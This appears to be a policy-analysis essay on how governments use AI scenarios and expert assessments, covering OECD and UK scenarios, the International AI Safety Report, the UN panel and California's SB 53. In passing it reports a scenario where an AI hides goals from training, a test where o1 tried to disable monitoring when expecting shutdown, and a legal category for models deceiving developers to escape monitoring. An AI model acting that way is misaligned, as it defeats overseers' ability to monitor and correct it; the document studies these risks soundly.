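| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and organisations give AI little autonomy, so few people lose their jobs. In Open Frontier, AI is as capable as in Slow Burn, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best, which makes AI cheap and cyberattacks hard to stop. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the United States and China race each other, and the leading system hides goals that it acquired in training.

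The UK exercise describes economic differences that an employment minister could not see from the OECD's capability scores alone. AI is equally capable in its two middle scenarios. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, firms use AI mainly to produce more, and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, unemployment reaches recession levels, and much of the profit leaves the UK.

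Scenarios are selected by judgement rather than sampled at random, so the share of scenarios in which something happens is not its probability. Unemployment reaches recession levels or worse in two of the five UK scenarios, but that does not make it 40% likely. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, used a lot of judgement in selecting its own AI scenarios. It reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations, and then discarded most of them. It left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, although it did not think those futures unlikely.

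### How officials are meant to use them

The Government Office for Science leaves UK policy interventions out of its scenarios so that officials can use each one as a baseline, adding their own policies to see what changes. The office recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they test a proposed policy against all five scenarios and note where it fails. In the third, they introduce a shock, such as safety checks that turn out to be ineffective, and ask whether their plans would still work. The office also tells officials to decide what they would monitor to tell which scenario was developing.

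Its worked example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios to test its strategies. The department interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector to check whether its versions were credible and complete. It assumed high AI capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it considered the important question for health to be how the UK deploys advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. Using only these three saves effort, but it means the exercise cannot identify plans that would waste money if AI improves more slowly than expected. The example describes how the department carried out the exercise, but not any policy it changed as a result.

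### Testing three options against four futures

Suppose the minister from the earlier example has to decide how to regulate frontier AI. The options are to wait, to make developers publish their safety practices and test results (transparency duties), or to make them obtain a licence before releasing their most capable models. The analyst scores each option from 0 to 100 for how well it would meet the minister's criteria in each OECD scenario. The scores are invented.

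| Option | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90 | 80 | 50 | 10 | 70 |
| Transparency duties | 80 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Licensing | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 40 |

Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score in the same scenario. If AI accelerates, licensing scores highest, at 80, so waiting, which scores 10, has a regret of 70. Transparency duties have regrets of 10, 0, 0 and 30 across the four scenarios. Licensing has regrets of 40, 20, 0 and 0. The 40 is for the scenario where progress stalls, because licensing then burdens developers for little benefit. A minister who wants to avoid a very bad mistake can compare each option's largest regret and choose the option where it is lowest. Here that is transparency duties, with a largest regret of 30.

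Changing one score can reverse the choice. If the analyst learns that published test results would be out of date before a regulator could act on them, and lowers transparency's last score from 50 to 30, transparency's largest regret rises to 50. Licensing, whose largest regret is 40, then becomes the better choice. The two options tie when transparency's last score is 40. The analyst should therefore find out how useful disclosure would be during very rapid progress before spending time on the other 11 scores.

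Robust decision-making applies the same reasoning to far more futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the approach at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer model to simulate a proposed policy under a very large number of assumptions and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They then revise the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again. They want a policy that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

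With this approach, the analyst can work out which probabilities would change the client's decision, without having to supply any at the start. With the original scores, licensing beats transparency on average only if the probability of acceleration is greater than the probability of stalling plus two thirds of the probability of slowing. If the minister gives stalling 10% and slowing 30%, acceleration would have to be more than 30% likely. The minister may feel sure that it is less likely than that without having an exact figure in mind.

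The method works best where analysts can model the consequences. Water planners, for example, can simulate how a reservoir would cope with a long drought. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI licensing system, so the results of testing one in 10,000 simulated futures would mostly reflect the analyst's guesses. For now, a small table that the minister can challenge is probably more useful.

### Does such a wide range help a minister?

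A minister could reasonably object that "somewhere between a plateau and superhuman machines" is too wide a range to guide policy. Preparing for Take-Off would be expensive, and a finance ministry will ask how likely it is. Without an answer, each side can cite the scenario that suits the policy it already prefers, "stalls" for waiting or "accelerates" for licensing, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

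The usual reply is that an honest range is better than a precise forecast that nobody can justify, and that a policy can be sensible in several futures at once. In the invented table, transparency duties rank at or near the top in three scenarios and are tolerable in the fourth, so the minister can adopt them without knowing which future is coming. Waiting has the largest possible regret in the table, though it may seem the cautious option.

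However, the reply depends on someone filling in the table. Hobbs and colleagues don't compare policies and only ask policymakers to consider the full range of trajectories. The UK guidance explains how to run a stress test but leaves the scoring to departments. The complaint is therefore fair when a minister receives only the scenarios, but much weaker once an analyst has used them to compare options. Even then, rough probabilities would help, because the choice between transparency and licensing partly depends on them.

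### What later measurements mean for "stalls"

The OECD published its scenarios in February 2026, using information available up to October 2025. The Government Office for Science, citing METR, reports that by February 2026 the best models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours. In the "Stalls" scenario, the limit in mid-2030 is only four hours. The starting point was already low, since Hobbs and colleagues give a figure of 217 minutes for GPT-5. Doubling that figure would still have put the limit at just over seven hours.

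In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a task length of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

The software figure in the "slows" scenario may soon be out of date too. It is two days, or 48 hours, which is only two doublings from 12 hours. If each doubling takes seven months, models would reach 48 hours in April 2027, three years ahead of the scenario.

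These results refute the number in the "stalls" scenario, but they don't rule out every kind of stall. METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software problems, and its standard is success only half the time. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that task lengths at 80% reliability are five to ten times shorter, which would reduce 12 hours to between about 1.2 and 2.4 hours. Success on long coding tasks is also compatible with the "AI as a narrow tool" scenario, in which progress in coding does not spread to other work. Progress could also stop later, and Hobbs and colleagues mention a future in which AI advances quickly until 2027 and then plateaus.

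The UK scenarios do not include a plateau, since even a capability score of 1 describes systems substantially better than those of 2026. The recent measurements make that choice understandable, but leaving out a plateau is a judgement about likelihood, which the office says is outside the scope of its work. The office also argues that more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty, but METR's results resolved a small part of it within months.

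The minister's choice depends largely on how the analyst treats "stalls", the first column of the table. Deleting it would cut the largest regret for licensing from 40 to 20 and leave transparency at 30, making licensing the better choice. Rescoring the column for a plateau at 2026 capabilities would be better than deleting it, because progress could still stop at that higher level. Waiting would probably score less than 90 in that future, since the systems already in use would be more dangerous, and licensing might score more than 50. If licensing came within 30 points of the best option, it would match or overtake transparency. The analyst can investigate this now by asking what a licence for existing models would cost developers and which harms it would prevent.

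## Scientific assessments without recommendations: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

The OECD's scenarios reached governments again in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, published on 3 February. The report is a scientific assessment, so it does not recommend policies. In July, a new United Nations panel published an assessment under the same restriction. Critics of the panel have asked whether an assessment without recommendations is enough.

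### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Like the OECD's expert group, the team writes for governments in general.

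More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, but a team of just over 30 wrote the text and decided which comments to adopt, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the result. Outside specialists read early drafts. The combined draft then went to an advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The senior researchers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten human survival, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects it to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did.

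Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated the members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel. According to Bengio and colleagues, the panel gave technical feedback only. A government's nominee could therefore point out an error or object to a sentence but not veto it. Governments have much more power in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI report avoids that bargaining, but a government can more easily dismiss a text it never approved.

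The UK government has published principles and procedures for the *International AI Safety Report* since February 2024. These require the writers to explain where and why experts disagree, and to present the debate objectively. If the contributors cannot reach consensus, the report can record dissenting views. These rules matter more than usual because one person has the final say on the report.

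The UK's role could also raise doubts. It commissioned the report and owns the copyright, and nine of the 14 members of the secretariat work at its AI Security Institute. The other five work at Mila, the Quebec institute Bengio is affiliated with. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report describes the AI Security Institute's role as operational support, and the writers had full discretion over the content. There is no sign that British officials changed a finding, but a government that distrusted the UK could not fully verify this.

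### The missing American nominee

The United States is not among the 29 countries, although the 2025 edition named its Department of Commerce. American officials commented on earlier drafts of the new edition, but Bengio has confirmed that the US declined to back the final version.

Neither side has given a public reason, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's request for one. The US may have disliked the content. It may also have been withdrawing from international agreements generally, since it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The timing of the US departure is also unclear. The UK government still counted 30 countries on the panel in July 2025, which is consistent with a late departure but does not prove it.

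The US government has not endorsed the report. The report lost little expertise as a result, since several of its writers work at American universities and the largest American developers reviewed drafts. The political loss was greater, because the US government has more power over those developers than any other government does.

### One finding at several lengths

The full report has more than 150 pages before the references. The team also produced an extended summary for policymakers, a three-page executive summary and a one-page list of key developments. Two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, covered important changes between the annual editions.

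The finding on what is making AI models better shows how much can be lost between the longest version and the shortest. The full report says, in a box at the start of its first section, that recent gains have come increasingly from "post-training" (refining a model after its initial training) and from giving the model more computing power when it answers. The box contrasts these with "increasing model size alone", so larger models still matter. The list of key developments likewise says that more computing power for initial training continues to help.

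In the report's executive summary, Bengio and colleagues first credit the progress to new techniques applied after initial training, then add in the next sentence that developers are still training larger and better models. IISD, a think tank that reports on international negotiations, kept the first sentence almost word for word in its summary of the report, writing that progress was "driven by new performance enhancing techniques after initial training", but left out the second.

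An official who read only IISD's version could conclude that the size of a training run no longer matters, and that a law aimed at the largest runs would be pointless. The full report does not support that conclusion. Every version of the report included the qualification, but the executive summary put it in a separate sentence that someone else could drop. People who write for busy readers should expect such omissions and put an essential qualification in the same sentence as the claim.

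Numbers can lose their conditions in the same way. According to the list of key developments, AI agents can "reliably" complete coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, but the list gives no success rate. Hobbs and colleagues, the OECD's scenario writers, give a figure of 217 minutes for GPT-5 at a 50% success rate. They estimate that requiring 80% reliability would cut this to between 22 and 43 minutes. The half hour and the 217 minutes therefore probably describe similar abilities. A minister who saw one figure in each document might think that the experts disagreed, or that AI had become much worse at coding.

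### What "likely" means

Most findings about the future of AI include no numbers, so readers depend on words such as "likely" and "plausible". The IPCC addressed the same problem by giving its terms fixed meanings.

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
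| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Bengio and colleagues use "likely" more loosely. They write in their executive summary that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", but they don't say by when. They also write that risk management measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents", which is practically certain because such incidents already happen. The second claim would need a much stronger term on the IPCC's scale.

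"Plausible" is even harder to interpret. The executive summary calls it plausible that progress before 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically, which covers nearly every possible outcome. It also describes current trends as consistent with continued improvement, but the fact that most experts expect AI to keep improving appears only in the introduction.

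Climate scientists can often calculate a probability from models and long records. A good argument against copying their scale is that, for most AI risks, the writers would have to ask experts for their opinions, and a label that means "66–100%" could make those opinions look like measurements. The IPCC also has a separate scale for confidence, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The International AI Safety Report does something similar in prose, drawing a distinction that officials can use even without a probability. It says there is robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, while the case for some future risks rests on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

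Fixed terms are also less clear to readers than they are to the scientists who chose them. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested the IPCC's terms in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They showed volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". They also varied widely, partly according to the volunteers' political ideology and beliefs about climate change.

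The researchers found that readers understood the terms better, whatever their politics, when the numerical range appeared next to the term in the sentence itself. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues reported similar results from 24 countries. Laypeople read the terms as too close to 50%, and adding the numbers helped.

This kind of misreading can change a decision. If a safeguard costs $8 million and would prevent a loss of $10 million, it is worth buying when the loss is more than 80% likely. A scientist who believes the probability is 95% might write "very likely", and a minister might read that as 70%. The government would then reject a safeguard that the minister would have supported if the scientist had written "95%".

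The volunteers were members of the public, and officials who read assessments for a living may do better. But the volunteers were reading terms with official definitions. Readers of the AI report have no definition of "likely" to look up, so their interpretations probably vary at least as much. The writers could add a range wherever they have a forecast to support it. The Forecasting Research Institute supplied some forecasts of AI capabilities for the 2026 edition. Where the writers have no forecast, they could describe the evidence without using "likely".

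### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, along with a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss AI policy. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, for three-year terms from 12 February 2026. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing his apparent links to a state-owned bank.

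This time the US gave its reasons. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, so the US seems to be objecting to what might follow from the panel's findings. Two of the panel's 40 members are American.

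At the same meeting, the UK urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The principles behind the International AI Safety Report were an obvious model.

Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel has a broader scope than the International AI Safety Report, which in 2026 narrowed its focus to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The panel also covers health, education, agriculture, the economy, culture and children's rights. But the Assembly barred it from covering military AI, so defence ministries will need other sources on autonomous weapons.

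The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members' terms began. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

### What speed cost

Ressa told reporters at the launch briefing that the panel had written the report in about a month and a half, according to the UN's machine-generated transcript. This speed meant that the newest figures, from May, were only about a month old, and that governments had the report in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

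But the panel had only six weeks to write its report. Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and explained that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. The short deadline gave members a strong reason to leave out contested findings instead of working through them. If they did, the report may understate the risks that experts disagree about most, including some of the most severe. A chair with the final say can include a contested finding and describe the disagreement.

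The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows signs of haste. The panel's members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where they presumably meant "unanimous". A cross-reference on evaluation leads to a section about market concentration, and the bibliography lists the International AI Safety Report twice.

Such slips are harmless, but the treatment of jobs is a more serious problem. The panel reports that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. The results could also differ because the researchers studied different groups of workers or used different methods,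 and the panel does not rule this out. Later, it says that current research supports no clear conclusion about the labour market. With another month, the members might have noticed that the first passage could lead an employment minister to start redesigning institutions, while the second could lead the same minister to wait for better data.

The panel also relied on earlier assessments, citing the International AI Safety Report several times, including on the evidence dilemma and on how far safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill. This was a sensible way to save time, but, as with the OECD's scenarios, a claim that appears in both reports may have only one source. Bengio leads both, and some of the other experts worked on both.

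### Should an assessment recommend anything?

Reporters at the briefing repeatedly complained that the panel had described rapid progress, weak safeguards and possible catastrophe but offered no advice. An Al Jazeera journalist asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. An AFP journalist compared the panel to the IPCC, which had spent years explaining climate science without getting governments to act.

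Bengio gave two reasons for the restriction. The first was that recommendations would draw the panel into disputes between governments and damage its ability to provide evidence. The second was that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. Ressa added that an assessment without prescriptions is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. In their view, recommendations belong in the Global Dialogue, where governments can negotiate over what they want.

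The argument about facts and preferences is the stronger of the two. In the hypothetical example of incident reporting, scientists could help estimate what a confidential reporting rule would reveal and cost, but they have no special authority to decide whether learning of one more incident is worth $500,000. The political argument has less support so far, since the US voted against the panel even though it made no recommendations.

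However, neither argument prevents a panel from comparing options. The IPCC makes no recommendations either, but one of its working groups assesses what different ways of cutting emissions would cost and achieve. The UN panel briefly does something similar for open models, with a table of four degrees of openness, from proprietary models to fully open development. It compares how much control each gives outsiders and how far the developer can still prevent misuse. Proprietary models give outsiders no control and developers the most power to prevent misuse, though the panel considers even that insufficient. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, outsiders gain some control and the developer loses almost all of that power. The panel leaves the choice to the reader. A minister could start from this table, although it doesn't include costs or estimate how much misuse each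 option would allow.

The panel is less careful elsewhere. Its chapter on human rights describes a move from content moderation to regulating the design of AI systems as the "most urgent governance shift required". This is effectively a recommendation, but the panel does not say which alternatives it considered or by what standard this one is the most urgent. That makes it harder to challenge than an open recommendation with a stated criterion. The panel also calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". It may be right, but the UN appointed the panel, and a sceptical government would want to see that option compared with the others.

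Readers also attribute recommendations to the International AI Safety Report that it does not make. The report lists stronger critical infrastructure and tools for detecting AI-generated content among the measures that build resilience, but IISD's summary says the report "calls for" them. The summary also says the report "recommends" combining several layers of safeguards, although the report only judges that combination more robust.

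The reporters had a point, but letting the United Nations panel make recommendations would not have fully solved the problem. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found only limited evidence of how well they work in practice. If nobody has measured what a licensing system or a reporting duty achieves, a panel that recommended one would mostly be giving its members' opinions. The panel lists the effectiveness of these instruments as a possible subject for one of its next briefs. That brief could help a minister choose between licensing and transparency duties without recommending either, provided that it estimates what each would achieve and cost.

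## From an expert report to a statute: California, 2024 to 2026

Unlike the UN panel, the experts who advised California had a client with a specific decision to make. On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, and asked for advice on what the state should do instead. He received their report in June 2025 and signed a narrower bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

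### The veto and the request

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, to be able to shut a model down completely, and to hire an outside auditor. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board would have issued guidance and set auditing standards.

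In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of where it was used. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

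Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Newsom said he was already working on such an analysis with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other experts. Li co-led a working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the state's supreme court, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Twenty other scholars contributed.

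The choice of Li was open to criticism. Fortune (2024) noted that her AI startup had raised $230 million and that she had publicly opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would harm American innovation. The group still recommended mandatory disclosure, though a supporter of the bill could reasonably have expected a report against regulation. It also showed its draft to people with very different views. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* names 24 reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, and lists none of them as an employee of an AI developer. The group published the draft on 18 March 2025 with a public feedback form, received more than 60 responses, and released the final version on 17 June.

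The report sets out eight principles and takes no position on any bill. It is neither a scientific assessment nor an options paper. The working group recommends kinds of policy, such as incident reporting, but doesn't compare them with a baseline or estimate what they would cost California. It describes incident reporting as comparatively cheap but also cites an estimate that the federal system for reporting cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years, so a state finance official would not know whether to plan for a low cost or a high one.

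Newsom also got little trajectory analysis. For the state of the technology, the group relied mainly on the first International AI Safety Report, which left the speed of future progress open. The group added newer test results but no forecast of its own. It mostly offered advice on how to make policy without knowing the trajectory. That was probably more useful, since a forecast precise enough to satisfy the veto message would have been hard to defend.

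### What the working group counted as evidence

The working group argues that evidence should include modelling, simulation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and comparison with historical cases, as well as harm that has already happened. For example, it points out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because physicists base that prediction on a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, whereas the group itself describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature.

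To make a historical comparison, an analyst finds an earlier case that resembles the present one, works out why it turned out as it did, and asks whether the same causes exist now. The group looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. Its three main cases are the internet, consumer products (chiefly tobacco), and energy. The internet's early designers left security weaknesses that later became hard to remove.

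In the energy case, a research institute told the American Petroleum Institute in 1968 that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, but the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. The petroleum institute published a booklet in 1980 that played down the risk, six months after an engineer warned its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. The working group concludes that governments should trust an industry's expertise but have independent third parties verify its claims, and that such checks could have led to better policy.

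The facts support the first half of this conclusion well. The companies understood the danger and misled the public about it, so a government should not rely on a developer's word. The evidence is weaker for the second half, which depends on what would have happened if independent assessors had been involved. By the group's own account, the companies' findings matched those of independent academics, so governments had independent evidence, and many still acted slowly. They lacked access to the companies' private research and a penalty for misleading statements about it. The example therefore supports rules on access and misleading statements more strongly than it supports third-party assessment.

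The group selected tobacco and energy because companies there had concealed what they knew, so these cases cannot show how often concealment happens. Its three short examples of successful regulation (pesticides, building codes and seat belts) make the selection more balanced. But officials decide which pesticides may be sold, and building codes set requirements such as the height of a stair. If these examples apply to AI, they support binding safety standards at least as much as disclosure.

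Simulation is harder to transfer from energy to AI. Climate researchers could check their forecasts against measured temperatures. For AI, the group cites results from tests. In one, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable a monitoring system in 5% of cases when researchers led it to expect a shutdown. Such a test shows that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use or how much damage it would do. The group accepts that these results probably don't indicate an immediate risk. It also cites the Stern Review, a British study which estimated that climate change could cost at least 5% of GDP a year and that reducing emissions would cost about 1%. Nobody has comparable estimates for frontier AI.

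### What the critics said and what changed

The last section of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* summarises the public feedback. Some respondents thought the comparison with tobacco and fossil fuel companies was unfair, because AI developers already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. The group kept both cases, but the final text has a disclaimer that AI companies' motives need not match those of tobacco or oil companies. The group also expanded its discussion of how regulators can reward good conduct as well as punish bad conduct.

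Other respondents asked what an "adverse event" was. The group put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition, so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones, but it did not write the definition, which left one of the most important choices to legislators. The group also added a discussion of whistleblowers who are not employees and strengthened its warning against relying on training compute alone to decide which models a law covers.

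Several people doubted that California had enough technical expertise to regulate AI, and a few doubted that meaningful oversight was possible. The group left this issue for future work, although it listed the capacity to investigate reports among the challenges of incident reporting. An options paper would have had to address the issue, because a rule that the state cannot enforce may be worse than the baseline.

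The group also had to update its evidence. In the three months between the draft and the final version, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The final text says that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown since the March draft.

Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the responses. But the group promised not to attribute comments to individuals, so readers of the summary cannot tell, for example, whether the complaints about the cost of reporting came mainly from companies. The authors also chose which criticisms to summarise. Outsiders could have checked that choice if the group had published the responses of everyone who consented.

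### From the principles to SB 53

The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 (California Legislature, 2025). Anthropic supported the bill, and several technology industry associations opposed it or asked for changes. The Senate gave its final approval on 13 September 2025 by 29 votes to eight (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

The next table compares the working group's recommendations with the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces. The law's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million.

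| Subject | Working group's recommendation | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Publish risks, safeguards, security practices and test results | Mostly adopted: large developers publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of its risk assessments |
| How people use the models | Publish information about use across the economy | Left out |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering dangers that break no law, and people who are not employees | Partly adopted: covers dangers that break no law, but not contractors |
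| Incident reporting | Require reports from developers, invite them from users, start narrow and revise | Partly adopted: both kinds of report, with a narrow definition that no agency can widen |
| Third-party assessment | Encourage independent evaluation and protect the researchers who do it | Mostly left out: developers describe how they use outside evaluators |

SB 53 gives legal force to promises that developers had made voluntarily. A large developer must follow its own published framework, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The energy case supports this rule best. A developer can redact trade secrets and security details but must explain why. However, the statute sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company with weak safeguards can comply by describing them accurately.

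SB 53 requires developers to publish a model's intended uses but not what people do with it. This omission is surprising because the working group cites an index of major developers' transparency in which the lowest average score, 15%, was for information on their models' effects after release.

For incident reporting, the legislature chose something close to the confidential option in the invented example. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the report is exempt from California's public records law. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public may also report incidents.

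The definition of an incident is much narrower than the minister's. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The theft of a model, for example, counts only once it has led to a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Suppose 20 serious incidents happen in a year, as in the invented example, and each has a one in 50 chance of injuring someone. If developers had to report only incidents that caused injury, there would be about a two in three chance that the state heard of none.

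The working group advised starting with narrow criteria, then having agencies review the reports and propose wider ones. It suggested giving agencies the authority to make such changes. SB 53 instead requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of the models and developers covered. It requires no similar review of the definition of an incident, and changing that definition would take a new law.

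SB 53's whistleblower rules go further than most. The working group had observed that existing protections tend to cover reports of lawbreaking, while an employee might see a serious danger that breaks no law. SB 53 protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on the general law, which protects reports of violations.

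SB 53 omits more of the working group's advice on third-party assessment than on any other topic. The working group calls such assessment essential because outside evaluators are more numerous and diverse than a developer's staff and do not depend on the company. It also recommends a safe harbour, a legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, because many developers' terms of service allow the company to ban these researchers or even take legal action against them. SB 53 contains no safe harbour, and the legislature removed a requirement in an earlier version for independent audits starting in 2030.

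The statute's findings reflect the cut. The group's sixth principle calls whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing "key instruments to increase transparency". The legislature repeated that sentence almost word for word but left out third-party evaluations.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. They removed the audits and the protections for contractors, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier. Some feedback on the working group's draft had made the serious argument that there were few established evaluators and no agreed standards for them to apply. But the audits would not have started until 2030, which left more than four years to develop both.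 The committee's account suggests that legislators dropped the audits because of bargaining rather than new evidence.

### Influence and resemblance

There is good evidence that legislators used the report. They cite it alongside testimony from hearings in the findings of SB 53, which also appear in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Several other findings repeat the report's principles nearly verbatim. The Assembly committee writes that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", quotes the report at length, and credits it with the combination of mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from the public. The Department of Technology must also consider how early, easily and verifiably a developer can tell whether the law covers it. These are the working group's three tests for a threshold, in the same order.

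*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), a press release from the Office of the Governor of California, also says that the law builds on the report. This is weaker evidence, because the governor had vetoed an earlier bill and had an interest in presenting this one as based on science. In the same press release, the report's three co-leads write more cautiously that the law "moves us towards" their principles of transparency and "trust but verify". That seems accurate, since the legislature kept most of the report's proposals on disclosure but few of those on verification.

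Other similarities between the report and the law are weaker evidence that the report influenced the law. SB 1047 already contained safety protocols, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, and the same senator wrote both bills. Many developers had published safety frameworks before the working group met. SB 53 would probably have included these elements without the group.

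The report also doesn't explain why Newsom's original objections stopped mattering. Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power, whether or not people use them in high-risk settings. It differs in the burden it puts on developers, requiring them to disclose their safety practices but dropping the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The report may have helped by making disclosure a respectable position between SB 1047 and no law at all. We cannot tell from the public record whether Newsom would have signed the same bill without the report.

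### How much evidence a law needs

The veto raised a general question about how much a government should know before it regulates. Rishi Bommasani, one of the California report's two lead writers, and his co-authors want policy to rest on the best available evidence and to generate more of it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell are more suspicious of the phrase "evidence-based policy". They warn that people can deliberately delay regulation by demanding a high standard of evidence, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did.

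The two groups agree on a good deal. The working group also describes how tobacco manufacturers, after the link between smoking and lung cancer was clear, supported research organisations that called for more studies. Neither group thinks governments should wait for observed harm before acting. Both favour rules that make developers disclose what they know, because such rules are useful even if the risks turn out to be small.

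They differ mainly in where they see the greater danger. The working group advises policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond existing technologies such as search engines. This prevents a government from blaming AI for dangers that already existed, and SB 53 accordingly excludes information that people could find elsewhere in a similar form. But somebody has to measure the added risk, and developers hold much of the data. If a regulator must prove marginal risk before acting, the risks that nobody has studied will receive the least attention, which is the neglect that Casper and his co-authors fear.

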